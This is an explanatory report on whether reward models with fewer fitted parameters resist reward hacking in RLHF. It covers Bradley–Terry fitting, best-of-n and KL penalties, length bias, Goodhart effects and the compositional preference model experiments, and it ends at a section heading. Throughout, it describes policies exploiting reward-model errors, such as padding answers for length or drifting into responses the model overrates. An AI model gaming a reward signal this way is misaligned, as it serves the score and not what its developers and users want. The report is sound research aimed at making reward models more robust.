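# Limiting reward-model capacity to resist reward hacking

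## What is a reward model, how is it hacked, and what does its capacity mean?

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The number should be higher the more a person would like the response. Developers use reward models in place of human judgement because people can't grade every response that a training run produces. Training then adjusts the language model, called the policy, so that its responses score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

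The reward model makes mistakes, and a policy that trains hard enough against it will exploit them. One proposed remedy is to limit the reward model's capacity, which roughly means giving it fewer parameters so that it is less able to fit chance patterns in its training data. Whether this is a good idea depends heavily on which parameters one counts.

### From pairs of responses to a score

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the procedure into three steps. People give feedback on responses, a reward model learns to imitate that feedback, and the policy trains against the reward model. To give feedback, an annotator usually compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), notes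 that people often find this much easier than writing an ideal answer.

To build the reward model, developers typically take a pretrained language model, remove the output layer that predicts the next word, and attach a "head" that produces one number instead. By the time the text reaches the head, the network has boiled it down to a list of a few thousand numbers. The usual head is just a weighted sum of that list. (Some papers say "preference model" for the whole thing.)

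What connects scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. If r(x, A) is the score of response A to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The model's prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, so a raw reward of 3.7 means nothing by itself, and researchers who want to compare two reward models must first shift their scores to a common zero.

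Training picks the parameters that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. For a pair in which the annotator chose A, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)).

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 0.69. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.37. If the annotator chose B, which had a predicted probability of only 0.31, the loss is 1.17. Training also pushes harder on the score difference when the annotator's choice had a lower predicted probability. The push equals one minus that probability, so it is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 0.69 if the annotator chose B.

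Annotators often disagree. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates between 63% and 77% across several well-known RLHF projects. Some of the surprising labels that most influence training are therefore mistakes or reflect one person's taste. A reward model with enough capacity can reduce its loss on them by relying on any incidental feature that distinguishes the two responses.

### Two ways of optimising against the score

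The simpler way to use a trained reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy produces n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The policy's weights don't change, so all the optimisation comes from selecting among responses, and a larger n means more optimisation.

Reinforcement learning does change the weights. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (most often proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which keeps each update small) makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers usually don't maximise the reward alone. They maximise

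average reward − β × KL(π, π₀),

where π is the policy being trained, π₀ is the policy it started from, and β sets how much drifting away costs. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log [π(y) / π₀(y)] over responses y drawn from the new policy. It is zero when the two policies agree, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Without such a penalty, Casper and colleagues report, language models in reinforcement learning often drift into nonsense text.

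This objective has an exact solution. The best policy gives each response y a probability proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β). Because the reward is in the exponent, errors in the reward model can have large effects. With β = 0.5, a response that the reward model overrates by one point becomes e², or about 7.4, times more probable than it should be, relative to correctly scored responses. If the reward model overrates it by two points, the factor is about 55.

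Best-of-n also moves the output distribution away from where it started, and the usual measure of how far is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Let u be the fraction of the starting policy's possible responses that have a lower reward than a given response, so that u is uniform between 0 and 1 for an ordinary draw. The best of n draws has density n × u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected responses gives log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.8 nats for n = 16, 4.5 for n = 256, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 therefore adds only about four nats.

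The formula is an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers treat it as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves the bound and shows that it isn't exact, using a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which earns more reward. However large n gets, the most that selection can do is always pick the better output, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps increasing. The formula is close to the true divergence when each individual response is so improbable that the n draws rarely contain a repeat, which is mostly the case for long free-form answers but not for one-word answers.

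KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n, because a policy can diverge a long way in directions unrelated to reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a given amount of optimisation, and it advises against using KL to compare the two methods.

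### Proxy reward, gold reward, and the case of length

A policy is optimised for a learned score, called the proxy reward. To see whether optimisation has gone wrong, an experimenter needs to check the results against a second score, called the gold reward. Ideally the gold reward would come from careful human judgement, but that costs too much to collect at every step, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They could then look up the "true" score of any response. Much later work copies this design, although, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, it can't be used to measure any difference between what the labels reward and what people actually want.

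As optimisation increases, the proxy reward keeps rising, while the gold reward typically rises for a while, then flattens and falls. Optimising past the gold reward's peak is called overoptimisation. The proxy–gold gap is the difference between the score the proxy predicts for the optimised policy and the gold score the policy earns. A gap alone does not show that optimising the proxy is harmful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the gold reward plus a constant. Both scores rank every response identically, so optimising the proxy does no harm despite the gap. The harm depends on whether the proxy's errors are concentrated in the responses that optimisation favours.

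Reward hacking is broader than overoptimisation and means gaining proxy reward through behaviour the designers did not want. It often shows up as overoptimisation, but not always, because an exploit can be present from the start or can raise the proxy reward without changing real quality.

The standard example is length. In many preference datasets, the longer response wins somewhat more than half the time. Longer answers tend to contain more, and hurried raters may mistake length for thoroughness. A reward model trained on such data can learn to reward length itself. Length is then a spurious correlate of preference, meaning that it predicts the preferred response in the data without being the reason for the preference. Suppose a reward model adds half a point per hundred tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Padding an answer from 100 tokens to 230 then raises its score by 0.65.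 Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gives a 66% predicted probability that people prefer the padded version, even though the padding adds nothing.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured length bias in three preference datasets and in reward models trained on them. The longer response was the preferred one in 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of comparisons, so the labels favored length only mildly. On WebGPT, the long-form question-answering dataset where the labels favored length least, the correlation between a response's length and its reward was still 0.72. Reinforcement learning against that reward model increased the average answer from 100 tokens to 230. When old and new answers of similar length were compared, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. On the other two datasets, 27% and 53% remained, so length explained less of the gain there.

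Their oddest result came from replacing the reward model with a reward only for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, simulated judges preferred the resulting policy's answers to the starting policy's answers 56% of the time, compared with 58% when it was trained with the learned reward model. The researchers concede that the judges may have favoured length. Even so, the small gap raises doubts about how well the reward model had learned what people value.

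Length bias remains a problem. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.37 between length and reward in an eight-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained to have no length bias.

Calling length "spurious" is a simplification, because some of its effect on ratings is real preference. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 responses that 1,396 people had rated. Features the preference survey didn't cover, including length, tracked the ratings at least as strongly as text measures of the qualities it did cover. But people who had asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in their ratings, and people who had asked for longer ones gave it more. A reward model can't easily separate this preference from the rest of the effect, because it is trained only on people's choices.

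*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) shows theoretically that if one considers every possible policy, no non-trivial proxy is safe from hacking. It suggests restricting the set of policies, restraining the optimisation, or no longer relying on optimisation, but it does not suggest limiting the reward model's capacity. On this view, a capacity limit can at most make the proxy's errors milder or harder for the policy to reach.

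### Four things called capacity

People who call a reward model "small" may have any of four quantities in mind.

The total parameter count, which is the figure in a model's name, includes all the numbers in the network. Most of these numbers got their values in pretraining, when the network learned to predict ordinary text.

Fitted parameters are the ones that training on the preference data adjusts. The distinction matters for reward hacking because a parameter that stays fixed during this training cannot memorise accidental patterns in the preference data. It may still carry a bias from pretraining.

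The number of input features is the number of aspects of a response that the final score can depend on. A network whose layers can all be retrained can learn almost any useful feature of the text, while other designs fix the set of features in advance.

Effective capacity is the capacity that remains after regularisation. Regularisation is any pressure during training towards simpler solutions, such as weight decay, which penalises large weights. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) notes that weight decay or dropout (switching off random units during training) can reduce capacity without changing the parameter count. *Mathematical Challenges in Deep Learning* (2023) gives the example of a curve with 100 parameters that behaves as though it had two, three or five, depending on the strength of regularisation.

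*Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) revives a measure of capacity from the early 1990s called effective dimensionality, which counts how many directions in parameter space the data determine. If λ measures how sharply the data determine one direction, and α is the strength of the regulariser, that direction contributes λ/(λ + α) to the count. Suppose a model has four parameters, with λ values of 100, 10, 0.1 and 0.01, and α = 1. The contributions are 0.99, 0.91, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 2, so the model behaves as if it had two parameters. Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023) used a related measure in *Learning Capacity* and found that the effective dimension of many deep networks is a tiny fraction of their parameter count, and that it changes with the number of training examples. Effective dimension therefore depends on both the model and its data, and can't be determined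 from the architecture alone.

Three reward models show how far apart these quantities can lie.

The first is a network of 400 million parameters, very small by current standards, with every layer trained on the preference data. *Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) built reward models of this size, but some of the training runs froze the lower layers, and the best one for reasoning used low-rank updates, which adjust far fewer numbers than the network contains. The reward model in *CRISP* (2026) is slightly larger, at 600 million parameters, but it is a clearer example because the researchers trained both the network and its head in full.

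We can also freeze a language model with seven billion parameters and train only the weighted sum at the end. The LLaMA model of that size passes 4,096 numbers to its head, according to the dimensions Liu and colleagues list, so the preference data determine only 4,096 weights. Fitting them is an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between two responses' lists of numbers. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, did this with a two-billion-parameter Gemma model and fitted 2,049 parameters. One reason to do this, according to *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), is that the frozen part already has general representations from a vast amount of text, and earlier work found that other networks were more robust after retraining only the last layer.

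In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) prompted a language model to grade each response on 13 named qualities, such as factuality and readability. They added the response's length as a 14th score and fitted one weight to each score.

| Reward model | Total parameters | Fitted parameters | What the score can depend on | Fitted parameters per pair, given 20,000 pairs |
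|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, trained throughout | 400 million | 400 million | Anything the network can learn to compute from the text | 20,000 |
| Large network, last layer only | 7 billion | 4,096 | 4,096 fixed, unnamed features | 0.2 |
| Weighted sum of scores | 3 billion, in the version that used the open model Flan-T5-XL | 14 | 13 named qualities and length | 0.0007 |

The network trained throughout has the fewest total parameters of the three but the most fitted parameters, almost 30 million times as many as the weighted sum. The table omits effective capacity because it would have to be measured. Heavy weight decay, for example, could cut the 4,096-weight head's effective parameters to a few dozen or barely reduce them.

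Using only a few inputs also doesn't guarantee that none of them can be exploited. Length is one of the 14 scores, so that model can reward length as directly as any other model.

### The proposal, and why it looks wrong at first

Go and colleagues mention limiting capacity as a defence almost in passing in their introduction. They argue that reward models overfit by picking up spurious correlations from the preference data, and that a policy under heavy optimisation then exploits those flaws. As one solution, they suggest building certain assumptions into the reward model "or limiting its capacity". Their own design does both, since it has very few weights and people chose in advance what those weights apply to. A good result for it would therefore not by itself show which of the two was responsible.

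The best-known experiment on the subject seems to contradict the proposal to limit capacity. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and the larger ones were more robust under optimisation. Theory can also support larger models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes hacking to the compression of complex human values into one crude score, and lists limited model capacity among the causes of that compression. On this account, a smaller reward model has more blind spots because it gives the same score to more responses that a person would tell apart.

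Much of the conflict may come from the word "capacity", which can refer to a reward model's total parameters or only to those fitted to the reward data. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the whole network, so a larger reward model has more of both. It also starts from a better pretrained language model, so a comparison across sizes can't show which change helped. Go and colleagues fitted fewer parameters without changing the pretrained model. Their 14-weight model and the conventional reward model they compared it with both used the three-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XL. By total parameters, the 14-weight model would be at the top of the range that Gao and colleagues tested, where reward models were most resistant to hacking.

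## Why might a reward model with few fitted parameters be harder to exploit?

A reward model with fewer fitted parameters may be harder to exploit because its scores contain less random error. The coefficients are estimated from a limited number of noisy choices, and fitting more of them adds more error to the scores. Optimisation favours responses that the reward model happens to overrate, so reducing this error leaves less overrating to exploit.

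This argument concerns estimation error, which comes from fitting limited, noisy data. A reward model can also have approximation error, which arises when the model is too simple to express what people prefer, however much data it gets. Removing coefficients usually makes approximation error worse, so whether a small reward model helps depends on which error does more damage under optimisation.

### How the error grows with the number of coefficients

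The argument is easiest to make exact for a reward model that computes d fixed features of a response and fits one weight to each. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bounded the error of such a model. They assumed that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula and that the true reward is itself a weighted sum of the same features, so there is no approximation error at all. With N comparisons, the typical error in a predicted score difference is then at most a constant times

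√((d + log(1/δ)) / N).

Here δ is the probability that the bound fails, and "typical" means the root-mean-square over the pairs in the data. Squaring the expression gives an error variance that grows roughly as d/N.

In suitable units, each coefficient estimated from N comparisons has a variance of about 1/N. The score's error is the sum of d such errors, one per coefficient. The variances of independent errors add, so the variance of the score's error is about d/N.

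When most pairs are closely matched, the usual large-sample formula for logistic regression gives a squared error of about 4d/N in a score difference, where d is the number of coefficients and N is the number of comparisons. With 20,000 comparisons and 14 coefficients (the number in Go and colleagues' model), the typical error is about 0.05 points. With the 4,096 coefficients of a last-layer head on a seven-billion-parameter model, it is about 0.9 points, and the formula understates the error at that size because it assumes that d is much smaller than N. An error of 0.9 points is close to the one-point error that made a response about seven times too probable in the earlier example with β = 0.5.

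Even when the network is frozen, d grows with the size of the language model. Liu and colleagues list models whose heads receive between 768 features, in the smallest GPT-2, and 12,288, in GPT-3. A last-layer head on GPT-3 therefore has sixteen times as many coefficients to fit as one on the smallest GPT-2.

The d/N rule doesn't carry over directly to a network that trains all its layers on preference data, because Zhu and colleagues held the features fixed to simplify the analysis. For the 400-million-parameter network described earlier, d/N is 20,000, which is meaningless as an error variance. Something like effective capacity would have to replace d.

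A toy example shows the same effect without any features. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) considers K responses to a single prompt, with the same number of annotations for every pair. One way to learn the preferences is to estimate a separate probability for each pair, which is flexible enough to represent people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The alternative is to give each response a score and predict every comparison from the scores.

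With 100 responses, the flexible method estimates 4,950 pairwise probabilities, while the scoring method estimates 100 scores. Each score draws on all 99 comparisons that involve its response, whereas each pairwise probability draws only on annotations of that pair. The upper bound on the worst error is larger for the flexible method by a factor of order √K, where K is the number of responses. For K = 100, Formenti and colleagues' formulas give a factor of about six at 95% confidence. Because these are upper bounds, the actual errors could differ by less. Formenti and colleagues also assumed that a single score per response generates the preferences. If people's preferences were circular, so that they preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, the scoring method would get some of them wrong no matter how many annotations it had.

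### Choosing the top score also selects for error

A reward model's random errors mostly cancel out when averaged over ordinary responses. They stop cancelling when a system keeps only the highest-scoring response, because a high score tends to reflect both quality and error in the response's favor. Auction theorists call this the winner's curse, since the winning bidder is often the one who overestimated the item most.

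*Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes an auction in which ten bidders estimate the value of the same item and one gets it exactly right. That bidder wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. By the same arithmetic, if a reward model scores only one of ten equally good responses without error, that response gets the highest score about once in 500 times.

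If n responses are equally good and the errors in their scores are normally distributed with variance v, the top score is too high by m√v on average, where m is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of m keeps growing slowly as n increases, from 1.77 for n = 16 to 3.24 for n = 1,000 and about 4.3 for n = 60,000.

Usually the responses differ in quality too, and then part of the selection finds real quality. Gao and colleagues derived how the credit divides. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed and with an average of zero. Among responses with proxy reward p, the expected gold reward is

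p × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the noise has half the variance of the gold reward, a response that scores 3 has a gold reward of 2 on average. This calculation is exact for normal noise and approximately right for noise confined to a narrow range.

This is called regressional Goodhart, after regression to the mean and Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The result is older than reward models. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same split for a system that repeatedly adopts whichever of several candidate changes measures best, and equates it with the breeder's equation, which predicts how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit.

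Together, the two results imply that using fewer coefficients reduces the noise, whose variance grows as d/N, so more of the optimisation goes into real quality. However, the formula treats X as the same in both reward models, and a model with fewer coefficients may capture less of X.

### A worked example

Suppose the true reward has variance 1 across the policy's responses. A reward model captures part of it, with variance q, and misses the rest, with variance 1 − q. Its score is the captured part plus noise with variance v. Approximation error is therefore 1 − q and estimation error is v. Assume for now that the captured part, the missed part and the noise are independent and normal.

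The score has variance q + v, so the best of n responses has an expected score of m√(q + v). By the regressional formula, a share q/(q + v) of that is real. The missed part has no connection with the score, so selection leaves it unchanged on average. Multiplying out gives

true gain = m × q/√(q + v)

proxy–gold gap = m × v/√(q + v).

The table compares a small reward model that captures 60% of the true reward's variance and has very little noise to a large one that captures 90% but is very noisy. In the last row, the large model has ten times as much preference data, which cuts its noise variance by a factor of ten.

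| Reward model | q | v | Gain the proxy predicts | True gain | Proxy–gold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.78m | 0.77m | 0.01m |
| Large | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.18m | 0.76m | 0.42m |
| Large, with ten times the data | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.97m | 0.92m | 0.05m |

With n = 1,000, the small model predicts a gain of 2.53 standard deviations, and the actual gain is 2.49. The large model predicts 3.83, and the actual gain is 2.47. The two models therefore select about equally good responses, even though the gap between predicted and actual gain alone would make the large model look badly hacked and the small one nearly perfect.

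The small model is only slightly better, even though the large model has fifty times its noise variance. The large model would be better if v fell below 0.47, which would take only about 6% more data. With ten times the data, the large model is clearly better, although its gap is still four times the small model's.

A small gap doesn't mean a high true reward. A reward model that gave every response the same score would have no gap, but selecting by it would be no better than choosing at random.

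Rescaling the scores can close the gap without changing which response wins, just as adding a constant can open one. Multiplying the large model's scores by 0.64, which is 0.9/1.4, would make the predicted gain match the true gain. (*Decision System Engineering* notes that its results, too, hold only for evaluators who don't shrink their estimates this way.) Rescaling does matter in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because smaller rewards pull the policy less far from its starting point, but raising β has the same effect.

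An accuracy test wouldn't distinguish the first two models either. In this example, the true gain divided by m is the correlation between the score and the true reward. Both models rank a random pair of responses correctly about 78% of the time, compared with about 87% for the large model with more data. If real errors were like this, a developer could ignore capacity and choose the reward model with the best accuracy on the policy's own responses. Treating capacity as a separate safety measure therefore makes sense only if real errors behave differently.

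### What happens to the qualities nobody scores

The most doubtful assumption in the example is that selection leaves the missed part of the reward unchanged. Qualities of a response often compete. A short answer may not have room for both caveats and examples, and a policy rewarded only for sounding confident may earn more reward by dropping the caveats.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved how bad this can get. Their model has these premises:

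- The world has L attributes, and a person's utility rises continuously with each of them.
- A resource constraint limits how much of everything there can be. More of any attribute uses up more of the resource, and each attribute has a floor below which it can't go.
- The proxy depends on only some of the attributes, J of the L, and rises with each of those.
- An optimiser pushes the proxy as high as the constraint allows.

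If the optimisation settles on a final state, every unscored attribute must end up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise a scored attribute, so the state would not be final.

That needn't be a disaster, since the floor may be tolerable, but the main theorem gives conditions under which it is. For any level of utility, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually leaves the person below that level if two conditions hold. Some unscored attribute must have a low enough floor, and the feasible states above any given level of utility must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, the second condition means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. It holds, for example, when utility and resource use are each a sum of one term per attribute, each attribute always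 uses at least some minimum amount of the resource, and the benefit per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the system starts with 2, 2, 6 and 6, for a total of 16, and optimises a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement. It can raise these two first by using spare resources and then by reducing the other two. If it passes through 5, 5, 5 and 5, utility reaches its maximum of 20, but the proxy can still increase. When the proxy reaches its own maximum, revenue and engagement are both 7.07, the other two are zero, and utility is 14.1, below the starting 16. Gold reward rises and then falls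 in a similar way in overoptimisation experiments.

This is a serious objection to small reward models, but it doesn't straightforwardly favour large ones, because the theorem applies to every proxy that omits anything, including one that scores 99 attributes out of 100. The theorem also concerns optimisation carried to its limit, while best-of-16 or a short training run with a KL penalty stops far earlier. And it doesn't apply where scored and unscored qualities don't compete for the same resources.

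Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that small improvements in a proxy with few attributes also improve true utility if the proxy scores the attributes that matter most per unit of resource in the current state and the optimiser doesn't waste resources. This is guaranteed only near the starting point, beyond which the designer has to stop optimising or choose a new proxy. A reward model with a few well-chosen inputs may therefore work well under light optimisation but fail under heavy optimisation.

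Later theory gives somewhat less reason for pessimism about proxies in general. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that any misspecification, however slight, is compatible with some catastrophic proxy, but the proof relies on a deliberately constructed one. According to the paper, more natural proxies would probably be mostly harmless if they had to meet a strict enough standard of agreement with human values.

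### Errors where the data run out

The d/N rule is weak because it averages the error over pairs like those in the training data, but a policy under optimisation produces different responses.

Suppose one feature records whether a response uses bullet points, and the two responses differ on this in only 200 of 20,000 pairs, or 1%. Only those 200 pairs determine the weight on bullet points, so its variance is about a hundred times that of a weight that every pair helps to determine. This variance barely affects the average error, because the feature does not affect the other 99% of pairs. But if the weight happens to come out too high, a policy can exploit the error by putting bullet points in every response.

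Optimizing against a reward model can go wrong even when the model has very few coefficients. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four possible responses in which always choosing the one with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected true reward, no matter how many comparisons there are. They analyse a remedy called pessimism, which scores each response at the low end of its plausible range and so lowers the scores of rarely compared responses. With pessimism, the loss in the same problem shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. How the comparisons are spread over the features can therefore matter more than the number of coefficients.

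Simplicity can also cause this kind of failure. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case where a model is accurate on average, uses data from a randomised experiment, and is checked on separate data. The treatment it recommends still achieves nothing, because the model has the wrong form and its errors lie where there are few data. According to the paper, plain linear regression behaves similarly when there are many variables.

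*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) gives a simpler model of such errors, in which each response is a list of d features, or a point in d-dimensional space. The true reward is a weighted sum of these features that depends only on directions within a smaller, k-dimensional space V. The learned reward matches the true reward on V, which is the space of familiar responses. In directions at right angles to V, the true reward stays constant, but the learned reward can have any slope because familiar responses never vary in those directions.

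With normally distributed responses, best-of-n then loses a fraction

1 − 1/√(1 + ρ²)

of the reward that perfect selection would have gained, where ρ² is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the true reward. If the two variances are equal, the loss is 29%. If the error has nine times the variance, it is 68%. This is the worked example again with q = 1 and v = ρ², except that here the noise comes from missing coverage and more data of the same kind wouldn't reduce it.

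Removing the directions outside V would make the learned reward identical to the true one, so best-of-n would pick the best response every time. This is the ideal case for limiting capacity, because the number of coefficients falls from d to k and the model loses nothing that people care about.

Nobody knows V in practice, however, as Yu and colleagues point out. Removing directions at random would be much worse than leaving them in. If all directions vary equally and a developer keeps a random 100 of 4,096, the reduced model captures on average only about 2.4% of the true reward's variance. The benefit comes from choosing the right directions, and a low parameter count is only a by-product. Yu and colleagues leave the coefficients unchanged and subtract a penalty from the scores of responses that seem to lie far outside V.

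### Why the true reward can fall

None of the models based on normal distributions can produce a fall in true reward. In the worked example, the true gain is a positive number times m, so it keeps rising with n however noisy the reward model is. The same is true of best-of-n in the model with the space V. Yet when Yu and colleagues used an ordinary reward model to select answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 samples.

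Gao and colleagues also concluded from their curves that regressional Goodhart wasn't the only problem. If it were, gold reward would always rise with proxy reward, but in their experiments it sometimes fell. They attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes responses outside the range of the training data and the link between score and quality breaks down. They liken this to the omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

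The distribution of a reward model's errors also matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the effect of optimising a measure depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. When very large discrepancies are rare but not rare enough, heavy optimisation can be harmful rather than just useless.

Suppose we change the worked example so that the large reward model with plenty of data wrongly gives a score of 10 to one response in 10,000, and that this response's true reward is 2 below average. With 16 samples, such a glitch almost never appears, and the selected response's true reward is about 1.6 above average. With 1,000 samples, there is a 10% chance of a glitch, and the selected response is still about 2.5 above average on average. With 60,000 samples, a glitch is almost certain to appear and be selected, so the selected response is about 2 below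 average. A test on a few thousand random pairs could easily miss the problem.

Spurious correlations can have the same effect. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the learned reward as a mixture of true acceptability and a spurious feature. If the two are correlated in the preference data but not in the responses the policy learns to produce, training can lower the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive beforehand.

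Fewer coefficients would help with some of these failures but not others. If a glitch scores highly because of a weight fitted to only a handful of pairs, a model without that weight can't make the mistake. (*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the amount of preference data as a limit in its own right.) But suppose longer answers are better up to about 200 words and worse after that. A reward model with a single weight on length can't represent the turning point. If most of its training answers were short, it will learn that longer is better, and collecting more short answers will only make that weight more precise.

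## What did a preference model with fourteen fitted coefficients show?

Go and colleagues ran the most direct trial of a reward model with very few fitted parameters. Their "compositional preference model", the 14-weight scorer described earlier, held up better under optimisation than a conventional reward model built on the same language model. It also picked clearly better responses on one of two datasets. But most of the improvement in responses seems to have come from asking a large frozen language model sensible questions, and it is hard to show that the small number of coefficients contributed anything.

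### How the score is built

A prompted language model first reads the conversation and rates the response from 1 to 10 on one quality at a time. The 13 qualities are helpfulness, specificity, understanding of the user's intent, factuality, ease of understanding, relevance, readability, sufficient detail, bias, attention to individual preferences, repetitiveness, attention to context, and excessive length. The scales for faults such as bias are reversed, so a higher rating is always better. The response's length in tokens is the 14th input. Go and colleagues rescaled every input to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the training data.

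Logistic regression then fits one weight λ to each input:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( Σ λ_c × [f_c(x, A) − f_c(x, B)] ), summed over c = 1, …, 14,

where f_c(x, A) is the rescaled rating of response A on quality c. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted sum of ratings as the reward. A regularisation penalty shrinks the weights.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for some history of the Mona Lisa. A correct answer names Leonardo and the Louvre, while a false one credits the painting to a "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" in the late 18th century. GPT-3.5 rated the correct answer higher by 1.05 on helpfulness, 0.64 on readability, 1.41 on factuality and 2.83 on attention to context, and rated the two equally on detail. The fitted weights for the first four qualities are 0.246, 0.184, 0.187 and 0.043, respectively. Multiplying each difference by its weight and adding the results gives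 0.76, so these ratings alone imply a 68% probability that a person prefers the correct answer.

In the same example, the false answer's factuality rating is 0.28 standard deviations above the training average. The regression can change how much factuality counts, but it can't correct the rating.

### Three tests

Go and colleagues took 20,000 preference pairs each from HH-RLHF, in which people compared an AI assistant's replies, and SHP, which contains human-written replies to Reddit posts. They built one version of their model with GPT-3.5 as the grader and another with the three-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XL. For the conventional reward model, they added a scoring head to Flan-T5-XL and fine-tuned the result. For best-of-n selection, a 780-million-parameter Flan-T5 generated 256 responses to each of 100 held-out prompts.

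The first test measured how much a reward model depends on which pairs are in its training set. The researchers trained two copies, A and B, on separate halves of 10,000 pairs each. They used A to pick the best of n responses, then scored the winner with B. If A's high scores reflect accidents in its own half of the data, B's scores should be lower. With the conventional model, B's scores were lower, and the gap grew as n rose to 256. The scores from the two 14-weight copies stayed close for all n. In a further run with less data, agreement between the 14-weight copies was stable once each had more than about 500 pairs, whereas the conventional copies agreed poorly, especially on small samples.

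The comparison between the two 14-weight copies is good evidence about estimation error, and it fits the rule that error variance grows as d/N. It is no evidence that either copy was right, since a reward model that scored only length would pass the same test perfectly. Both copies used the same grader, so any mistake in the ratings affected both and did not show up in the comparison.

The second test followed Gao and colleagues' design. The gold rewards came from two existing DeBERTa reward models, one for each source of pairs, which other developers had trained on larger datasets. The gap between proxy and gold scores grew with n for every method, but for the 14-weight models it was smaller and began at a larger n.

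The third test compared each reward model's best-of-16 choice with a random response from the same 16. Claude 2, a language model not used in the grading, judged which response was better.

| Reward model | Rank correlation with gold, HH-RLHF | Rank correlation with gold, SHP | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 weights, GPT-3.5 as grader | 0.997 | 0.981 | 0.810 | 0.672 |
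| 14 weights, Flan-T5-XL as grader | 0.926 | 0.928 | 0.742 | 0.580 |
| Conventional, Flan-T5-XL | 0.665 | 0.057 | 0.588 | 0.564 |

The rank correlations compare average proxy and gold scores across values of n. The average proxy score of the selected responses rises with n almost by construction, so a correlation near 1 means that the gold score kept rising too. The conventional model's 0.057 on SHP means that the gold score did not consistently improve as n grew. The 14-weight models did better here even though the labels came from a trained network, whose outputs a weighted sum of 14 ratings could not have reproduced exactly.

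The win rates are less one-sided. When both models used Flan-T5-XL, the 14-weight version led by 15 points on HH-RLHF, more than three standard errors, but by only 1.6 points on SHP, well within the noise. The GPT-3.5 version has the best figures everywhere, but its win rates come from a single run. Computing costs also limited it to n = 16, so its near-perfect correlations show little about how it would behave under heavier optimisation.

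### How much of this was due to having few coefficients?

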